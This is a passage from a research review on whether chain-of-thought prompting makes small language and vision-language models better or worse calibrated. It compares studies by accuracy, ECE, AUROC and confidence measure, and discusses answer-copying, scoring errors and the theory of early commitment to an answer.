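The model was still badly overconfident after reasoning. With the longest reasoning, 26% of its answers were wrong, yet its mean confidence was 0.984, so its confidence in the wrong answers must have averaged at least 0.94. It made fewer mistakes but was about as confident in them as before. At the clinic's threshold of 0.8, at least 92% of all answers would go straight to staff. The paper doesn't report AUROC, which can't be calculated from the averages it gives.

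### What the unusable answers could hide

Hiremath and Hiremath made 1,368 calls and obtained 574 usable answers to the trick questions, or 42%. They discarded refusals, responses that broke off early and confidence expressed only in words, such as "moderately confident". They warn that an unsure model may be more likely to respond in these ways, which would make the remaining answers look too confident. Longer responses may also contain a readable number more often, so the four levels may cover different questions. They don't report how many usable answers they obtained at each level.

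The 42% figure probably overstates the loss for the 8B model. The 1,368 calls include both ordinary and trick questions, and they appear to include a 70-billion-parameter model at all four levels, although the paper reports that model's results only for direct answers. If the 70B model produced no usable answers at the other three levels, it contributed at most 141 of the 574 usable answers (47 questions with three seeds). The 8B model would then have supplied at least 433 of a possible 564, or at least 77%.

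If the missing answers were spread evenly, about 33 out of 141 at each level, accuracy would fall within a rough range of 35% to 59% for direct answers and 57% to 80% for the longest reasoning. The low end assumes that all the missing answers were wrong, and the high end that all were right. The two ranges barely overlap, so missing answers are unlikely to explain the whole improvement, though they could explain more of it if most of them fell at one level. Mean confidence is less reliable than accuracy because the filter specifically removes hedged answers.

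### When confidence rises but accuracy does not

Llama's confidence was already 0.954 under the direct prompt, so it had little room to rise. Ding, Ni and Bi (2025), in *Do LVLMs Know What They Know?*, used a format that left more room for an increase. The models they tested wrote "certain" or "uncertain" after each answer, and the reasoning prompt also told them to analyse step by step.

The study is mainly about vision-language models, which take an image along with text, but it also tested their text-only counterparts. It could do this because each question in the Dyn-VQA benchmark has one version with an image and one with only text. For example, one version asks how many humans have landed on "this planet" and shows a picture of Mars, while the other names Mars in the text. The researchers used about 550 questions from Dyn-VQA, 550 from MMMU Pro, a set of expert-written questions with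 images, and 500 from Visual7W, which tests basic visual understanding.

Ding and colleagues report neither ECE nor AUROC, but their counts are enough to calculate both. If "certain" counts as 1 and "uncertain" as 0, the ECE is the share of answers for which the word did not match the outcome. A two-valued score also has a simple AUROC:

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \text{share of right answers marked certain} - \text{share of wrong answers marked certain}\bigr).$$

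The table gives each figure without and then with the reasoning prompt.

| Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, text only | Dyn-VQA | 28.5% → 29.4% | 0.27 → 0.35 | 0.63 → 0.71 |
| Vicuna 1.5, text only | Dyn-VQA | 14.1% → 19.9% | 0.85 → 0.70 | 0.50 → 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Dyn-VQA | 18.5% → 21.2% | 0.24 → 0.22 | 0.64 → 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Visual7W | 43.8% → 49.2% | 0.42 → 0.39 | 0.61 → 0.61 |
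| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | MMMU Pro | 45.6% → 64.4% | 0.51 → 0.32 | 0.51 → 0.62 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | Dyn-VQA | 8.8% → 8.4% | 0.47 → 0.46 | 0.63 → 0.58 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | Visual7W | 39.2% → 38.4% | 0.59 → 0.61 | 0.52 → 0.51 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | MMMU Pro | 20.2% → 15.5% | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.50 → 0.48 |

The first row is a clear exception to the accuracy explanation. Reasoning barely changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5, the text-only counterpart of the 7B vision model, but raised the share of answers marked "certain" from 21% to 55%. The share of all answers that were wrong but marked "certain" rose from 10% to 30%. The model went from slightly underconfident (a gap of −0.07) to clearly overconfident (a gap of 0.26).

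This conclusion does not depend on treating "certain" as exactly 100%. Answers marked "certain" were right 53% of the time without reasoning and 45% of the time with it, so the word became a less reliable sign of a correct answer.

Reasoning made this model's "certain" label less trustworthy, but AUROC still improved because the share of answers marked "certain" rose more among right answers (from 40% to 84%) than among wrong ones (from 14% to 43%). "Uncertain" also became a better warning of error, as the share of answers with that label that were right fell from 22% without reasoning to 10% with it.

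*Multiple Choice Questions* (2025) found that the models it tested became more confident when they reasoned before choosing an option, and that the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Calibration got worse for most of the models.

The Qwen2.5-VL rows fit the accuracy account better. ECE fell on all three sets of questions, and most on MMMU Pro, where accuracy rose most. The LLaVA rows provide little evidence about reasoning, because Ding and colleagues found that this model tended to answer without reasoning despite the instruction.

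### Reasoning about the answer or about the confidence

Ding and colleagues also had the model answer in one turn and judge its answer in the next, with the reasoning prompt only in the second turn. This shows how reasoning affects confidence when accuracy cannot change, although it isn't chain-of-thought prompting in the sense used here.

Reasoning before the judgement helped Qwen2.5-VL on Dyn-VQA but not on MMMU Pro. On Dyn-VQA, it cut the share of answers that were wrong but marked "certain" from 67% to 32%, and AUROC rose from 0.58 to 0.71. On MMMU Pro, that share stayed at 37% and AUROC fell slightly, from 0.55 to 0.52. Reasoning before the answer did cut the share on MMMU Pro, from 38% to 21%, but this improvement seems to come mostly from better answers rather than better judgement of the same answers.

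Reasoning in the second turn did not help LLaVA. On Dyn-VQA, wrong answers marked "certain" rose from 74% to 85% of the total. On the other two sets, LLaVA labelled almost everything "certain" with or without the prompt.

Asking for confidence in a separate turn also made confident errors more common. Even after reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL was wrong but "certain" on 32% of the Dyn-VQA questions, compared with 14% when it gave its answer and confidence together without reasoning. Ding and colleagues suggest that an earlier answer in the conversation makes the model more likely to affirm it. Hiremath and Hiremath also asked for confidence in a follow-up, which may partly explain why their figures were so high from the start.

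### Medical images

Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, provide the largest set of comparisons. They asked vision-language models 670 yes/no and 1,342 open-ended questions about medical images. Five of the models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. The researchers measured the confidence each model stated, from 0 to 100%, and the agreement among 20 sampled answers. Another language model judged whether the open-ended answers were correct.

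They conclude that chain-of-thought prompting offers "little to no benefit", based on averages over the 7B and 8B models. These averages combine quite different effects, as their detailed results show (again given first without reasoning, then with it).

| Model | Questions | Stated confidence: ECE | Stated confidence: AUROC | Sample agreement: ECE | Sample agreement: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
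| Qwen3-VL 2B | Yes/no | 0.200 → 0.302 | 0.559 → 0.596 | 0.235 → 0.230 | 0.586 → 0.668 |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | Open | 0.414 → 0.447 | 0.590 → 0.684 | 0.356 → 0.292 | 0.695 → 0.734 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Yes/no | 0.184 → 0.208 | 0.600 → 0.733 | 0.219 → 0.219 | 0.551 → 0.608 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Open | 0.363 → 0.376 | 0.710 → 0.709 | 0.401 → 0.309 | 0.643 → 0.766 |
| InternVL3 2B | Yes/no | 0.190 → 0.314 | 0.599 → 0.590 | 0.181 → 0.224 | 0.693 → 0.642 |
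| InternVL3 2B | Open | 0.421 → 0.488 | 0.543 → 0.597 | 0.250 → 0.263 | 0.782 → 0.749 |
| InternVL3 8B | Yes/no | 0.169 → 0.194 | 0.522 → 0.570 | 0.151 → 0.141 | 0.663 → 0.714 |
| InternVL3 8B | Open | 0.353 → 0.347 | 0.614 → 0.610 | 0.230 → 0.217 | 0.764 → 0.762 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Yes/no | 0.376 → 0.408 | 0.558 → 0.573 | 0.122 → 0.235 | 0.598 → 0.575 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | Open | 0.541 → 0.495 | 0.603 → 0.642 | 0.259 → 0.367 | 0.706 → 0.628 |

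The ECE of stated confidence got worse in eight of the ten comparisons, and by 0.04 on average over all ten. AUROC improved in seven, also by 0.04 on average, and fell by less than 0.01 in the other three. As in text-only Qwen2.5, reasoning made stated confidence less accurate as a probability but somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Reasoning worsened calibration most in the smallest models. In the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 families, it raised the ECE of stated confidence by an average of 0.08 at 2 billion parameters and 0.01 at 8 billion. Two families is a small sample, but the difference appears in both and for both kinds of question.

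Byun and colleagues don't report accuracy alongside these figures, so we can't tell how much of the worse calibration came from higher confidence and how much from worse answers. Worse answers probably contributed for Qwen3-VL 2B on yes/no questions. If the model was overconfident in every bin, its ECE of 0.302 with reasoning means its accuracy was at most 70%, because confidence can't exceed 1. It got 74% of these questions right when the researchers sampled direct answers.

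### How often repeated samples agree

In the medical study, the effect of reasoning on sample agreement depended mainly on the model. Reasoning improved the AUROC of sample agreement for both Qwen3-VL models on both kinds of question, and cut ECE on open questions by 0.06 and 0.09. For LLaVA-NeXT, reasoning raised ECE by about 0.11 on both kinds and lowered AUROC. InternVL3 got worse at 2 billion parameters and changed little or improved slightly at 8 billion. An average over the 7B and 8B models shows almost no effect because the gains for Qwen3-VL and the losses for LLaVA-NeXT largely cancel.

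The only text-only result for this score shows better calibration with step-by-step prompting. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, gave LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct 200 short factual questions and drew 16 samples for each. Adding "Let's think step by step" reduced root-mean-square calibration error from 0.271 to 0.212. This metric squares the difference in each bin, averages the squares and takes the square root, so it gives large errors more weight than ECE does. With the same bins, it is never smaller than ECE.

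The source of this improvement is unclear, because the paper reports neither accuracy nor AUROC for the reasoning prompt. Reasoning usually adds little accuracy on questions that depend on recalling a single fact, so it seems more likely that separate chains of thought led to different wrong answers. That would lower agreement among the answers and bring it closer to the model's accuracy.

The gain is also small compared with the effect of wording. When Matta and colleagues rephrased questions without changing their meaning, the model's confidence varied by 0.498 on average, and by 0.488 with the reasoning prompt.

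*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) also reports that reasoning lowered the ECE of sample agreement for a small model, Gemma 3 4B, on all four image benchmarks. On three of them, however, reasoning raised the ECE of a score based on the model's output probabilities.

### Direction of effect by study

The table below shows how a reasoning prompt changed each measure in small models. "Better" means lower calibration error or higher AUROC, and a dash means the study gives no figure for the comparison. The entries for Hiremath and Hiremath use the recovered ECE range, and those for Ding and colleagues use values calculated from their counts.

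| Study | Model and questions | Confidence score | Accuracy | Calibration | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiremath and Hiremath | Llama 3.1 8B, trick questions | Stated, 0 to 1 | Higher | Better | – |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen2.5, text-only facts | Stated, certain or uncertain | Almost unchanged | Worse | Better |
| Ding and colleagues | Vicuna 1.5, text-only facts | Stated, certain or uncertain | Higher | Better | Better |
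| Ding and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL 7B, three image sets | Stated, certain or uncertain | Higher | Better | Better on two, unchanged on one |
| Ding and colleagues | LLaVA 1.5 7B, three image sets | Stated, certain or uncertain | Lower | Almost unchanged | Slightly worse |
| Byun and colleagues | Five models of 2B to 8B, medical images | Stated, 0 to 100% | – | Worse in 8 of 10 comparisons | Better in 7 of 10 |
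| Byun and colleagues | Five models of 2B to 8B, medical images | Sample agreement | – | Better in 5, worse in 4, unchanged in 1 | Better in 5, worse in 5 |
| Matta and colleagues | LLaMA-3 8B, short factual questions | Sample agreement | – | Better | – |

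## Does the answer change with how confidence is measured and scored?

Most of the studies so far used a single confidence score. *The Cost of Reasoning*, a March 2026 study of vision-language models, calculated three scores for the same models and questions. Its results show that the same reasoning prompt can make one score less trustworthy and another more trustworthy.

The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models: Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3-VL 8B, InternVL3 9B and the larger Qwen3-VL 32B. They ran each model on four image benchmarks, for 16 model-benchmark pairs. Oxford-IIIT Pet asks for the breed of a cat or dog, OK-VQA needs outside knowledge about a photo, MathVista contains maths problems with pictures, and MMMU-Pro-Vision shows expert-level questions as images. The direct prompt allowed only the answer, and the chain-of-thought prompt told the model to think step by step first.

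For answer-token probability, the researchers multiplied the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For sample agreement, they drew ten responses and took the share that gave the most common answer. The third score, self-evaluation, is closely related to P(True), the method from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* that Kapikiran and colleagues also used. Self-evaluation uses "yes" and "no" in place of A and B. Under the reasoning prompt, the model also reasoned before judging its answer, so a change in self-evaluation combines the effects of reasoning before answering and reasoning before judging.

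The table gives results for two of the small models, first without reasoning and then with it. The last three columns are expected calibration errors (ECE).

| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy | Answer-token probability | Self-evaluation | Sample agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 9B | Pets | 63.1% → 65.5% | 0.090 → 0.241 | 0.182 → 0.342 | 0.189 → 0.150 |
| InternVL3 9B | OK-VQA | 54.3% → 43.0% | 0.061 → 0.194 | 0.284 → 0.402 | 0.223 → 0.202 |
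| InternVL3 9B | MMMU-Pro-Vision | 28.9% → 29.8% | 0.168 → 0.468 | 0.388 → 0.372 | 0.408 → 0.354 |
| InternVL3 9B | MathVista | 63.7% → 62.6% | 0.047 → 0.200 | 0.247 → 0.243 | 0.179 → 0.125 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | Pets | 79.3% → 76.2% | 0.061 → 0.170 | 0.198 → 0.260 | 0.143 → 0.103 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | OK-VQA | 55.9% → 52.1% | 0.199 → 0.270 | 0.330 → 0.382 | 0.227 → 0.217 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | MMMU-Pro-Vision | 38.1% → 46.0% | 0.485 → 0.525 | 0.528 → 0.384 | 0.528 → 0.336 |
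| Qwen3-VL 8B | MathVista | 63.6% → 70.4% | 0.214 → 0.224 | 0.326 → 0.233 | 0.242 → 0.135 |

Reasoning worsened the ECE of answer-token probability in 13 of the 16 pairs but improved the ECE of sample agreement in all 16. It improved the ECE of self-evaluation in ten pairs and worsened it in six. Reasoning also changed which of the three scores most often had the lowest ECE, from answer-token probability (13 pairs) to sample agreement (13 pairs).

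InternVL3 on MathVista is the clearest case of the effect depending on the confidence measure, because reasoning hardly changed the model's accuracy. With reasoning, the ECE of answer-token probability more than quadrupled, from 0.047 to 0.200, while the ECE of sample agreement fell from 0.179 to 0.125.

The prompt seems to have raised answer-token probability and lowered sample agreement. As before, the sum of accuracy and ECE gives a rough estimate of mean confidence. This sum rose in 15 of the 16 pairs for answer-token probability and fell in 15 of 16 for sample agreement, where accuracy is that of the most common answer. On MathVista, InternVL3's sum rose from 0.68 to 0.83 for answer-token probability and fell from 0.84 to 0.79 for sample agreement.

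This limits the accuracy explanation, which assumes that confidence hardly changes. Self-evaluation fits that explanation fairly well, since its ECE moved in the opposite direction from accuracy in 13 of 16 pairs. Answer-token probability does not fit, because its ECE rose in six of the nine pairs where reasoning raised accuracy.

The study's main measure of ranking is the prediction rejection ratio, which describes how quickly the error rate falls as the least confident answers are discarded. A ratio of 0 matches discarding at random, and 1 matches discarding every wrong answer first. For answer-token probability, the ratio fell in all 16 pairs. For InternVL3 on MathVista, it dropped from 0.75 to 0.15, while the ratio for sample agreement rose from 0.53 to 0.70. The exception for sample agreement was pet breeds, where its ECE improved but its rejection ratio fell for all four models.

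Reasoning raised the ECE of answer-token probability in both Qwen3-VL models, by an average of 0.06 at 8 billion parameters and 0.03 at 32 billion. This is weak evidence that reasoning harms calibration less in larger models, because on OK-VQA the ECE rose more in the larger model.

### How a written conclusion makes the answer token near certain

The cafeteria question from earlier can show why the scores differ. Suppose six out of ten reasoning texts end in 9, three in 27 and one in 3. Each text states its result just before the answer, as in "so they have 27 apples". The model then only has to copy the number, and it gives the copied token a probability of about 0.99 whether it is 9, 27 or 3.

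Answer-token probability is therefore 0.99 in all ten responses, although four of them are wrong. The model's uncertainty is now in which reasoning text it writes, and answer-token probability misses this because it is measured after that text is written. Sample agreement, at 0.6, reflects the uncertainty because each sample contains a new reasoning text. In the notation used earlier, *p*(*a* | *x*, *r*) is close to 1 for the answer that each *r* leads to, while *p*(*a* | *x*) is about 0.6 for the most common answer.

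*The Cost of Reasoning* calls this "implicit answer conditioning". The researchers tested it using the reasoning that Qwen3-VL 8B had written for 3,900 OK-VQA questions. They masked every mention of the model's answer in that reasoning, left the answer itself unchanged, and recalculated its probability. As a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

| Reasoning text before the answer | Rejection ratio, OK-VQA | Rejection ratio, MathVista |
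|---|---|---|
| None (direct prompt) | 0.498 | 0.522 |
| Complete | 0.141 | 0.115 |
| Answer masked | 0.475 | 0.200 |
| Random tokens masked | 0.210 | −0.032 |

On OK-VQA, hiding the answer restored nearly all of the lost ranking quality. This is good evidence for copying, since the answers and their accuracy stayed the same. On MathVista, hiding the answer restored much less. A line such as "23 − 20 + 6 =" determines the answer even when the result is hidden, so masking cannot remove the commitment to that answer. The control shows that masking also damages the calculation itself.

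Other tests support this. The final answer had a higher probability when the reasoning mentioned it more often, even among wrong answers. On MathVista, the final answer's probability rose during the reasoning at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong. The length of the reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because longer reasoning was associated with lower confidence.

The most direct test of copying is in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, an Amazon paper by Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues. It tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on answering everyday-knowledge questions and on sorting messages into safe and unsafe, with 64 responses per question. In 94.6% to 99.9% of responses, depending on the model and task, the model gave its final decision a probability above 0.99, but accuracy was only 67% to 82%.

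Yaldiz and colleagues then replaced the model's reasoning on a question with reasoning written for a different question, which led to a different option. The model switched to that option in 92% to 100% of cases, and its probability for the new answer was again close to 1. Because the score stays near 1 even when the reasoning belongs to another question, it cannot be measuring whether the answer is true. They conclude that the model merely extracts the decision from the reasoning, and that decision tokens "do not carry confidence information".

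That is right about how high the scores are, but it understates how informative their order is. Before any further training, AUROC for these models was between 0.66 and 0.72 on two safety benchmarks, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Even tiny differences between scores, such as 0.999 and 0.9999, therefore help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

When the confidence score is always close to 1, ECE is close to the error rate. In the Amazon results, accuracy and ECE sum to between 0.97 and 0.99 for all 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On the everyday-knowledge questions, ECE falls from 0.30 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.17 at 8 billion, almost entirely because the larger model is more accurate. A study using this score would find that larger models reason with better calibration, even if their confidence were no more informative.

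Qwen3 models were trained for long reasoning, so the Amazon experiments do not isolate the effect of a prompt. Neither does *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026), which compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off. In the 8-billion-parameter model, answers with higher probability were more likely to be correct with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with it on. The masking experiment, by contrast, used an instruction-tuned model and an ordinary chain-of-thought prompt.

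As early as 2023, *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues) found a rise in this kind of overconfidence in the original LLaMA models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, four worked examples with explanations raised the 7B model's accuracy from 22% to 41%, but also raised its ECE from 0.070 to 0.238. The 13B and 30B models followed the same pattern. The comparison prompt had no examples, so the results don't show how much of the change was due to reasoning. Examples without explanations can also raise ECE. On SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive, one such example raised the 7B model's ECE from 0.038 to 0.142.

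### When repeated samples agree too little

Sample agreement avoids the copying problem, but it is not automatically calibrated. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of when it should be. They focus on base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. For each question they draw 50 responses and group those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count together. The model's prediction is the largest group's answer, and its confidence is that group's share of the responses. They call a model "semantically calibrated" if its confidence matches how often its predictions are correct.

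Suppose that on some questions a base model's largest group of answers has a 70% share but is right only 60% of the time. The model would predict text better if it gave those answers slightly less probability. Training rewards better prediction, so Nakkiran and colleagues argue that it should already have made every such adjustment that was easy to learn. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such adjustment would help.

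The remaining step is a conjecture. To make the adjustment, the model must be able to predict, before it writes the first word, how its answers to the question would be distributed. This is plausible when the question asks for a capital city, but much less so for a maths problem that the model solves in writing, because the answer depends on steps it has not taken yet. The theory therefore predicts that base models are calibrated when they answer briefly, and that reasoning can disrupt this calibration. It also gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning or similar training on preferences, which does not reward accurate prediction of text.

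Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions. Nearly all the base models, including models below 1 billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and calibration did not depend on how accurate the model was. So small size alone does not make a model overconfident by this measure. Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

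The researchers also tested the conjecture by training a small add-on for Qwen2.5 base models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to predict, from a maths question alone, the distribution of the model's own final answers. The model tended to be well calibrated where the add-on learned to do this well, but calibration was poor where it could not, mainly with reasoning.

The base models became underconfident on maths when they used reasoning. On GSM8K, their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. If 30 of 50 reasoning samples give the same answer and the other 20 contain various errors, the confidence is 0.6. If the most common answer is right on nearly all questions with this confidence, the ECE on those questions is close to 0.4.

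These results seem to conflict with *The Cost of Reasoning*, where reasoning improved the calibration of sample agreement every time. The difference is probably due to how well calibrated the models were without reasoning. Base models that answer briefly are already calibrated, so a fall in agreement relative to accuracy makes them underconfident. The instruction-tuned vision models started out overconfident, with an ECE of 0.14 to 0.75, so the same kind of fall brought them closer to calibration. Whether a model ends up overconfident or underconfident also depends on how difficult the questions are. Nakkiran and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models with reasoning were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on a set of mostly competition problems.

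The result also depends on which answer a researcher grades. If a model's reasoning reaches the right answer 60% of the time on every question and its wrong answers vary widely, the most common answer is nearly always right, so an agreement of 0.6 looks badly underconfident. But if the researcher attaches the same 0.6 to one response chosen at random, that response is right 60% of the time and the ECE is 0. Software that returns one response therefore needs a different calibration test from software that returns the majority answer, even if both calculate agreement in the same way.

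Agreement between samples is a better measure of confidence when a model's errors are scattered. If the model keeps making the same mistake, its samples agree on a wrong answer and the confidence score is high. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, they matched 38% of the time for Qwen3 8B with its reasoning mode off and 51% with it on. The rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks and two model sizes.

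Reasoning also reduced the number of problems with several wrong answers, from 117 to 25 for the 8B model on MATH-500. The model therefore makes fewer errors, but agreement is less able to detect those that remain. This may explain the pet breed results, where agreement had a better ECE but a worse rejection ratio, though nobody has tested that.

### How scoring errors can imitate an effect of reasoning

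All of these comparisons depend on software correctly extracting the model's answer and confidence. Reasoning changes the form of a response, so software that works on direct answers can fail on reasoned ones. In their May 2026 audit of small models, Karmakar and Chatterjee documented several such failures, each of which could produce a difference in measured calibration that has nothing to do with the model.

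The study's standard program for scoring multiple-choice questions read the answer from the first character of the response. This works for direct prompts, but responses with reasoning usually begin with a word such as "The", "Looking" or "Let", so the program marked most of those responses wrong. On ARC-Challenge, the apparent accuracy of the five main models fell by 72% to 88% in relative terms. Four of the five scored below 25%, the level of random guessing.

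The researchers then rescored the same responses in two ways. The first used a program to search for phrases such as "the correct answer is" and recovered 93.8% of the lost accuracy on average. The second added "Final answer:" to the end of the reasoning and made the model choose a single letter, which recovered 102.7%. This gave the mean accuracy of 0.808 mentioned earlier, compared with 0.796 for direct prompts.

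Suppose the models had stated a confidence of 0.90 under both prompts. The overconfidence gap would be 0.10 for direct answers. With reasoning, it would be 0.76 under the first-character program and 0.09 under the last-character program. A researcher who trusted the first-character program would report that reasoning made calibration much worse, when it had barely changed the gap.

Measured AUROC would also be distorted, because most of the answers marked wrong would actually be right. If true accuracy is 0.808 and the program accepts only 14.2% of answers, all of them correct, then about 22% of the answers it marks wrong are actually wrong. If the marking errors are unrelated to confidence, a true AUROC of 0.70 would be measured as 0.54.

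Scoring errors are harder to spot when they don't push accuracy below chance. Qwen2.5 7B sometimes repeated itself or reached the 256-token limit before finishing. Its accuracy was 71.0% when scored by the phrase-searching program and 89.6% when scored by forced choice. Both methods are reasonable, but at a fixed confidence of 0.90, the model would be overconfident by 19 points under the first method and almost perfectly calibrated under the second.

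#### Which token, and which probability

Answer-token probability raises a similar problem. Karmakar and Chatterjee measure it at the first token of the response, before the model has reasoned, and point out that it is not the probability of the answer the model gives after reasoning. Comparing this probability with the correctness of the final answer will miss the copying effect, which arises only at the end of the response.

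Studies also differ in whether they use the raw probability of the chosen letter or normalise it so that the probabilities of the option letters add up to 1. Across 125 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt, the two resulting ECEs differed by 0.149 on average, and by more than 0.20 in about a quarter of cases. The largest difference was for Mistral 7B on film reviews, where a prompt with a changed output format gave an ECE of 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with normalised ones.

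An invented example shows how this could be mistaken for an effect of reasoning. Under a direct prompt, the four option letters have a total probability of 0.90, and the chosen letter has 0.54. Under a reasoning prompt, words like "Let" take most of the probability at the first token, so the letters total 0.10 and the chosen one has 0.06. The normalised score is 0.60 both times. If accuracy is 60% under both prompts, the normalised ECE stays at 0, while the raw ECE rises from 0.06 to 0.54. The model looks severely underconfident by the raw score under the reasoning prompt, but only because its response starts with a different word.

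#### Confidence that the program cannot read

A program can use stated confidence only if the model writes a number in the expected form. For Mistral 7B, one ordinary wording of the question produced a readable number in 0.2% of cases on film reviews and 20.6% on ARC-Challenge. Two other wordings produced one in 100% of cases on ARC-Challenge, so an average over wordings would hide the failure. Asking for a percentage instead of a decimal raised the first wording's ARC-Challenge figure from 20.6% to 77.6%.

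Unreadable replies distort the results most when they are concentrated in certain kinds of answer. This is a risk in Hiremath and Hiremath's 8B experiment because its filter removed hedged replies. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It states a confidence of 0.95 for 80 answers, and 56 of those are right. It has low confidence in the other 20, and four of those are right. Under the direct prompt, it expresses that low confidence only in words, so the program drops those 20 answers. Under the reasoning prompt, it writes 0.30 for them, so the program keeps them.

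| | Readable answers | Accuracy of readable answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt | 80 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Reasoning prompt | 100 | 60% | 0.22 | 0.67 |

The answers and the model's uncertainty are the same in both rows, but reasoning appears to have lowered accuracy by ten points and enabled the model to recognise its mistakes. The error can also go in the opposite direction if long reasoning causes the model to stop following the answer format or run out of tokens on the hardest questions.

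#### A difference in wording

Even with perfect scoring, comparing one direct prompt with one reasoning prompt mixes the effect of reasoning with the effect of wording. Across four prompts that did not ask for reasoning, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied by 37 points, while Qwen2.5 7B's varied by about 5. A researcher testing the Gemma model could therefore find that reasoning helps a lot or hurts a lot, depending on which direct prompt served as the baseline. If confidence stayed fixed, most of that difference would carry over to ECE. Karmakar and Chatterjee found no reliable relationship between size and sensitivity to wording among models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, so this error may not cancel when researchers compare models of different sizes.

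### What a trustworthy comparison has to report

Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend that researchers publish their scoring rules, keep the full responses, report how often they could read the confidence, and try a second wording of the confidence request. A test of reasoning prompts needs a little more than that. At a minimum, it should report:

- accuracy, mean confidence, ECE and AUROC under each prompt, for the same questions, so that readers can separate a change in confidence from a change in accuracy;
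- which confidence score it uses, and preferably sample agreement alongside a score from a single response, because the two can move in opposite directions;
- for answer-token probability, the position of the token and whether the score is raw or normalised;
- for sample agreement, the number of samples, the sampling settings, and whether accuracy refers to the most common answer or to a single response;
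- the rule that extracts the final answer, with a check by hand on some reasoned responses;
- the share of responses with a readable answer and confidence under each prompt, and the results for questions that were readable under both;
- results for more than one wording of the direct prompt and of the reasoning prompt.

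## What in the written reasoning pushes confidence up or down?

A reasoning prompt can change ECE just by changing accuracy. It can also push answer-token probability towards 1, because the final token copies a conclusion the model has already written. Neither effect explains why stated confidence sometimes shifts when accuracy hardly does, as it did for text-only Qwen2.5, so researchers have looked for causes in the reasoning text. One theory is that a model settles on an answer early and then treats its own argument for that answer as evidence. Another is that a model gives an answer higher confidence when the answer appears to be its own. A third is that confidence depends on the form of the reasoning, especially on whether it covers alternatives before the conclusion.

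### Early commitment to an answer

Hiremath and Hiremath call the first theory "hypothesis lock-in" and divide reasoning into three stages:

1. The model draws an initial hypothesis, *h*₀, from the answers it considers likely.
2. It writes the reasoning token by token. Each token depends on the question, *h*₀ and the text so far, so the model is more likely to write something that agrees with *h*₀ than something that contradicts it.
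3. It gives an answer and a confidence based on the question and the whole chain.

In the frog problem, *h*₀ might be day 10. The model could then write that the frog gains one metre every 24 hours, that the wall is 10 metres high, and that 10 divided by 1 is 10. Each line supports day 10 and confidence rises, even though that answer was already wrong before the reasoning began.

To make this precise, Hiremath and Hiremath define the consistency of a chain as the share of its first *t* tokens that support *h*₀:

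$$C_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \mathbf{1}[\text{token } i \text{ supports } h_0].$$

They assume that confidence never falls as *C*ₜ rises, but a longer chain does not by itself raise *C*ₜ. If every token supports *h*₀ with probability 0.3, the expected share of supporting tokens is 0.3 after ten tokens and after a thousand. So they also assume that tokens become more likely to support *h*₀ as the chain grows. This second assumption is plausible, but it already contains much of their conclusion, and they did not test it.

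The theory also assumes that correctness depends only on *h*₀, so a model that starts with the wrong answer ends with it. This strong form of the theory implies that longer reasoning cannot change accuracy and can only make the model more confident in its mistakes. The 8B model's results contradict this. If the usable answers cover the same questions, the longest reasoning corrected more than half of the wrong answers.

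Hiremath and Hiremath concede that real models can revise a hypothesis partway through. When they do, the theory doesn't predict whether the overconfidence gap will grow or shrink, because that depends on how many errors the model corrects and how much more confident it becomes in the rest. In their experiment, confidence had almost no room to rise, so the number of corrected errors determined whether the gap grew or shrank.

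Their examples of confident errors don't support the theory much either. In one, the model is told that all A are B and all B are C, and is asked whether all C are A. It wrongly answers yes with a confidence of 1.0, both directly and after brief reasoning. Lock-in predicts that, but ten of the eleven examples listed are direct answers, where the model was certain of a wrong answer without writing any reasoning first.

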